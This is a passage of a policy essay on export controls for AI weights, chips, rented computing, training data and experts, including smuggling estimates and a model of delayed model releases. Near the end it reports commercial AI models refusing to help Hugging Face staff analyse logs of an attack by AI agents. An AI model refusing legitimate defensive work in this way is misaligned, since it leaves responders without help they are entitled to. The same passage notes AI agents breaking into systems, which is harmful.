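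Countries that do not make leading models have a further objection to export controls on weights, which is that they want models a foreign government cannot cut off. On 12 June 2026, foreign users of Fable 5 lost access within hours because of a decision by a government they had not elected. A ministry or hospital running downloaded weights on its own computers would have been unaffected. The United States has shown the same preference for local copies in its own weapons work, by having OpenAI install the o3 model on a closed network at Los Alamos. A country that wants this independence needs either published weights or a supplier willing to provide a private copy, and export controls threaten both. If China's final rule restricts new releases, these countries will have even fewer options.

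Instead of a ban, Amodei proposes compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that the decision to release a model would depend on what it can do. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten China too. It is harder to see why the United States or China would let tests block a model because it is good at breaking into the other's networks.

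Anthropic has a stake in its own proposal, since it sells closed models and would already have the staff to comply with a testing rule. The proposal is still better targeted than a restriction on all large models, because the military value of a copied model depends so much on the task. A published model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software would give a hacking unit most of what it needed. Restricting general vision models, however, would have done little against Russian attack drones, because the public model they use is only a small part of the weapon.

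### Before the first copy escapes

A thief who steals a model's weights once has the whole file and gains nothing by stealing it again. If the thief publishes the weights, guarding that model no longer does any good. Almost all the benefit of guarding a model therefore comes before the first theft.

The number of copies matters for the same reason. Suppose a company and its partners keep a model's weights at 20 sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance of losing them each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With five sites it would be about 5 percent. Each new cloud region, foreign data centre or private installation adds to the risk, even if it is as well protected as the others. Requiring a licence to send weights abroad can reduce this risk by making the company justify each site. Requiring a licence for foreign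 customers to use the model over the internet does not change the number of sites.

Model weights don't need protection for as long as a bomb design, which is still dangerous after eighty years. A company could keep its newest model on a few isolated machines, accept slower work for some months, and relax the rules when public models catch up. It would have to be more careful with weights that reveal how to build the next model, or that have a dangerous ability no public model has matched.

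Such a schedule is awkward for the company because it requires the strictest protection between the end of training and the model's release. A new model is worth most to a thief then, but the company's own researchers also want to test it, improve it and use it to write code. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people who can reach them falls to the low tens, while others thought so small a number neither necessary nor practical. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people use the model, with most of the company's own staff limited to tightly restricted software that does not let them copy the weights.

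## Controls on chips, data and skilled people

Laws cannot recover a model's weights once they are public or stolen, but the holder still needs chips to run them, and many more chips, along with data and expertise, to build a successor. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can therefore still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. The physics of nuclear weapons is public, and governments have followed similar reasoning in restricting uranium and plutonium.

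### How chips compare with fissile material

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build |
| Visibility | Inspectors weigh and count it | Ordinary trade goods, in servers that smugglers can relabel |
| Substitutes | None for the bomb itself | Older chips in larger numbers, Chinese chips, rented chips |
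| Smallest useful amount | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 64 chips for a production service running Kimi K3 |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Roughly three to five years before replacement |

The production of AI chips is easier to control than the production of centrifuges. If Kemp is right, nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge, but only a few companies can make a leading AI chip. Once sold, however, chips are much harder to track than uranium, because a van could carry eight servers containing sixty-four of them, and millions of similar chips are in legitimate use.

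A control that stops most chips but not all of them can still limit the scale on which an army uses AI, because half as many chips run roughly half as many AI agents. Uranium differs in that a state with half the amount needed for a bomb has no bomb, while the full amount gives it a weapon that can change its neighbours' behaviour.

Renting has no nuclear equivalent. A company in Beijing can send work to chips in Norway without anyone moving a chip across a border.

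### The American rules in late 2026

The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. Chinese buyers soon found ways around them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rule relied too heavily on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. The rule's drafters also underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips.

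Since then Washington has loosened one part of the system and tightened another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but 16 of them were enough for one user to run Kimi K3.

Renting chips abroad remained legal until November 2026 because the US Commerce Department did not treat remote access as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre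 will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient's parent company is American, and formally abolishes the Biden administration's export category for model weights.

The November rule works mainly by controlling chips rather than rental contracts. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about those existing arrangements could be challenged. The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would settle the question of the government's authority. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the bill has passed the House with bipartisan support, while industry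 groups and foreign governments oppose such a broad power over an international service.

### How chips still reach Chinese users

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His statement about smuggling carries some weight because it was against the company's interest. American prosecutors had already brought at least five cases, which allegedly involved firms that looked legitimate, transit through South-East Asia and relabelled goods (EconoTimes, 2026, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*).

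It is harder to say how many chips get past the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (*No Red Flags*, 2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip industry, and much of the evidence is private.

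The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them, so an ordinary Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia also adds to it. Nanos and colleagues rely more on price. Servers arriving in China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these shipments at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips at eight per server. Some of these chips could be H200s that the American government licensed. But Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that by May 2026 Nvidia's forecast left out all data-centre revenue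 from China, so licensed sales were probably small then.

Licences can also go to the wrong buyer. Mills describes a licence approved for H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on an American trade blacklist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that licensed sales add to China's supply and make enforcement harder. One likely reason is that an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer evidence of a crime.

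Renting avoids most of these risks. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had access to the chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary, and that this subsidiary supplied 73 percent of the data-centre company's revenue in 2025. Nvidia had begun to limit such rentals before the November rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's partners had to reserve 51 percent of their capacity for customers from outside China.

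China's top nuclear weapons laboratory is among the blacklisted organisations that have found ways around US chip export controls, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that universities have done the same. Such buyers may need only a few servers, and small shipments are the hardest to catch.

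China is also making more of its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which is more advanced than the 14-nanometre limit the controls aimed to enforce. By 2025 Chinese makers had 41 percent of China's market for AI servers, and Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022, according to Mills. These shares do not show how good the Chinese chips are or whether there are enough of them. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million by November 2026, which suggests that Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's for some buyers.

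### Training a model and running a copy

The threshold in the November rule shows how differently chip controls affect training and use. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

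| Task | What 760 H200 chips could do |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | Finish in about 14 years |
| Run a model with one trillion parameters | Hold 47 copies, at 16 chips each |
| Run 10,000 agents | Do it with chips to spare if well tuned, or fall far short if badly tuned |

The first row uses the earlier assumption of 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold at one data centre could not train a leading model there quickly enough to be useful, but it could run a copied one at large scale.

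It could also rent 760 chips at each of ten data centres. The rule adds together centres that work as a single linked system, as most training runs require. Agents that work separately do not need such links, so ten unconnected sites can run them about as well as one large site. Training by trial and error falls in between, because much of it is running the model on practice tasks.

An army with stolen weights would probably use chips already in China rather than rented machines, whose owner might notice. If smugglers delivered even 1 percent of the 220,000 chips in the trade estimate to the army, it would have 2,200, enough for 34 installations of the size that Moonshot recommends for K3. Stopping such deliveries would require almost perfect enforcement. Slowing the training of successor models is a more realistic aim, because a company that wants to keep up with the American leaders needs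 tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, year after year.

Chip controls make it harder for a rival to train its own model, so the rival gains more by stealing one. This makes protecting model weights more important.

### Training data made to order

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that American policy ignores training data, the other main ingredient of a model. AI companies can no longer collect enough useful data by copying the internet, so they pay firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor to create specialised data. Dagher says American firms also sell such data to Chinese laboratories, whose models benefit from it, and that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

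The data trade includes finished data sets and continuing services, which call for different controls. A buyer can copy a finished data set, so a ban helps only if it comes before delivery. A continuing service, in which experts write new problems or grade a model's answers, is more like a chip because the experts' time is limited. A rival that loses the service keeps the data it already has but must find someone else to write the next set.

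Chinese developers may not find it very hard to replace American sellers of training data. China has plenty of scientists and programmers, and foreign experts can work for a company in a third country. A developer can also get part of the same benefit cheaply by distilling a stronger model. A ban on American sales would probably cost little, since it would affect a handful of companies, but it might not achieve much. Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse a Chinese model would be without the purchased data.

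Most of this data also has little to do with weapons. It might make a general model better at programming, which would help a hacking unit, but it would not include the battlefield images that a drone's vision model needs.

### Experts who change employers

Skilled people are harder to control than data, because much of what they know is not written down. Liang Mong-song, a leading engineer at TSMC, moved to its South Korean rival Samsung and in 2017 became joint head of SMIC, which later made Huawei's 7-nanometre processor. Many other people and machines contributed to that chip, but a manager who has brought several generations of chips into production can save a company many failed attempts.

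Governments can restrict particular kinds of work. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. This rule is practical because the factories are known and the work goes on for months. A rule against passing on AI methods would be much harder to enforce, since some of the most valuable ones take only a conversation to explain. California, where many leading AI companies have offices, does not even let employers bar staff from joining a competitor.

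Treating foreign researchers more strictly can backfire. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, of being a communist, and prevented him from leaving the country for five years. They then let him go to China, where he led its missile programme. American AI companies also employ many researchers from abroad, and the United States could lose more knowledge by driving them away than it would protect.

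| Input | Best point of control | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Manufacturers, before the first sale | Resale through other countries | Lost sales and disputes with partners |
| Rented computing | Data-centre owners | Front companies; use below the threshold | Checks on customers; lost business |
| Finished data sets | Before delivery | The buyer can copy and resell them | Probably small |
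| Experts' services | Contracts with American firms | Experts elsewhere can do similar work | Lost income for those firms |
| Skilled staff | Particular factories or secret projects | People remember what they learned | Fewer foreign recruits; less personal freedom |

Of the five, new chips offer the strongest control for slowing the training of rival models. Rented computing is the easiest to cut off after a mistake, because the owner still has the chips. This is also an argument against restricting rentals too tightly, because if a Chinese company turns from rented chips to smuggled ones, the United States can no longer switch them off.

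### Self-sufficiency, allies and research

Huang has argued that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). On this view, controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, and the revenue pays for better chips. The rise in Chinese chipmakers' market share since 2022 is consistent with this view.

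Supporters of the controls can reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, as part of its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan, though the controls may have hastened the effort. China's dependence on American chips is also useful to the United States only if it is willing to stop supplies, and even then Chinese developers would go on training models for years with the chips already sold to them.

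Both sides could be right about different periods. A control might slow Chinese AI for five years but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterward. That would be worthwhile if the next five years are decisive, but not if the contest lasts for decades. Counting on a permanent gap is also risky, since China built hundreds of J-20 fighters with an engine that was less advanced but good enough.

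The harm to partner countries is already visible. Nvidia halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, and Nanos and colleagues write that banks there have suspended loans for related projects. The exception for American-owned companies makes this worse for local companies, because a Malaysian data centre may need a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. Supporters of the controls can reply that smugglers did use the region as a route and that licences remain available. But the United States also needs these governments' help with enforcement. Malaysia's minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Singapore said it did not condone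 companies that used its name to evade other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026).

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that wider controls would probably slow AI development in the United States too. Exempting small users can reduce the damage to research. The November threshold, for example, lets a Chinese university rent several hundred chips for medical work. But several hundred chips are also enough to run a copied model, so a threshold that exempts researchers cannot prevent that use.

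### Whom a delayed release delays

A developer can also control when its model becomes public. Commey models this decision with three groups that want access. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies, can steal the model, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly have to wait for a public release. Defenders are the many organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws. The developer can keep the model under its own control, give selected defenders a copy before releasing it, or publish the weights at once, with or without safeguards.

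If adversaries find an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ per year, the chance they still lack one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publishing the model at the start would then add *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to their expected capability at that date, where *q* is how useful the model is to them. The same formula applies to defenders, with their own λ and *q*. In the main example, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, publication adds 0.43 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.47 to the defenders', so withholding the model would deprive defenders of slightly more than it would adversaries.

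The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. If λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and the model is equally useful to both, publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. In either case, opportunistic attackers gain almost the full value of the model because they have few other sources.

An early copy helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ and the delay lasts τ years, the chance of this is

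μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In the main example μ is 2.5, an average of about five months. A six-month delay then succeeds 60 percent of the time, and even an endless one succeeds only 72 percent of the time. If adversaries needed just four months on average, close to the lag of the best open models, the six-month delay would succeed 43 percent of the time. With slow defenders and very fast adversaries, Commey calculates a chance of 11 percent for a full year's delay.

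Delaying adversaries' access to a model helps most when defenders can repair their systems quickly, when most of the organisations at risk get early copies, and when adversaries have few substitutes. It does little against a state that already has an equally good model.

Safeguards meant to stop attackers from misusing AI models can also obstruct the people responding to an attack. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Earlier access to a withheld model would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

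Commey chose the model's values as illustrations and did not estimate them from data, so the results cannot establish which policy is best in practice. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of 2,048 combinations of values, an early copy for defenders in 31.3 percent and permanent control in 18.3 percent. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy will work. Permanent control's share fell to 7.7 percent with a narrower range of values and rose to 32.3 percent with a wider one.

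The model also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. But a release like Kimi K3 gives everyone a substitute on the same day, which would remove much of the adversaries' advantage in speed, though not their advantage in hardware. In a version of the model that allows for the time needed to put published weights to use, immediate release is better than giving defenders an early copy only if defenders can put the weights to use faster than sophisticated adversaries can. Chip controls could slow the adversaries down. However, a foreign intelligence service is more likely than a small hospital to have 64 suitable chips, so the hospital would probably need a company to run the AI model for it.
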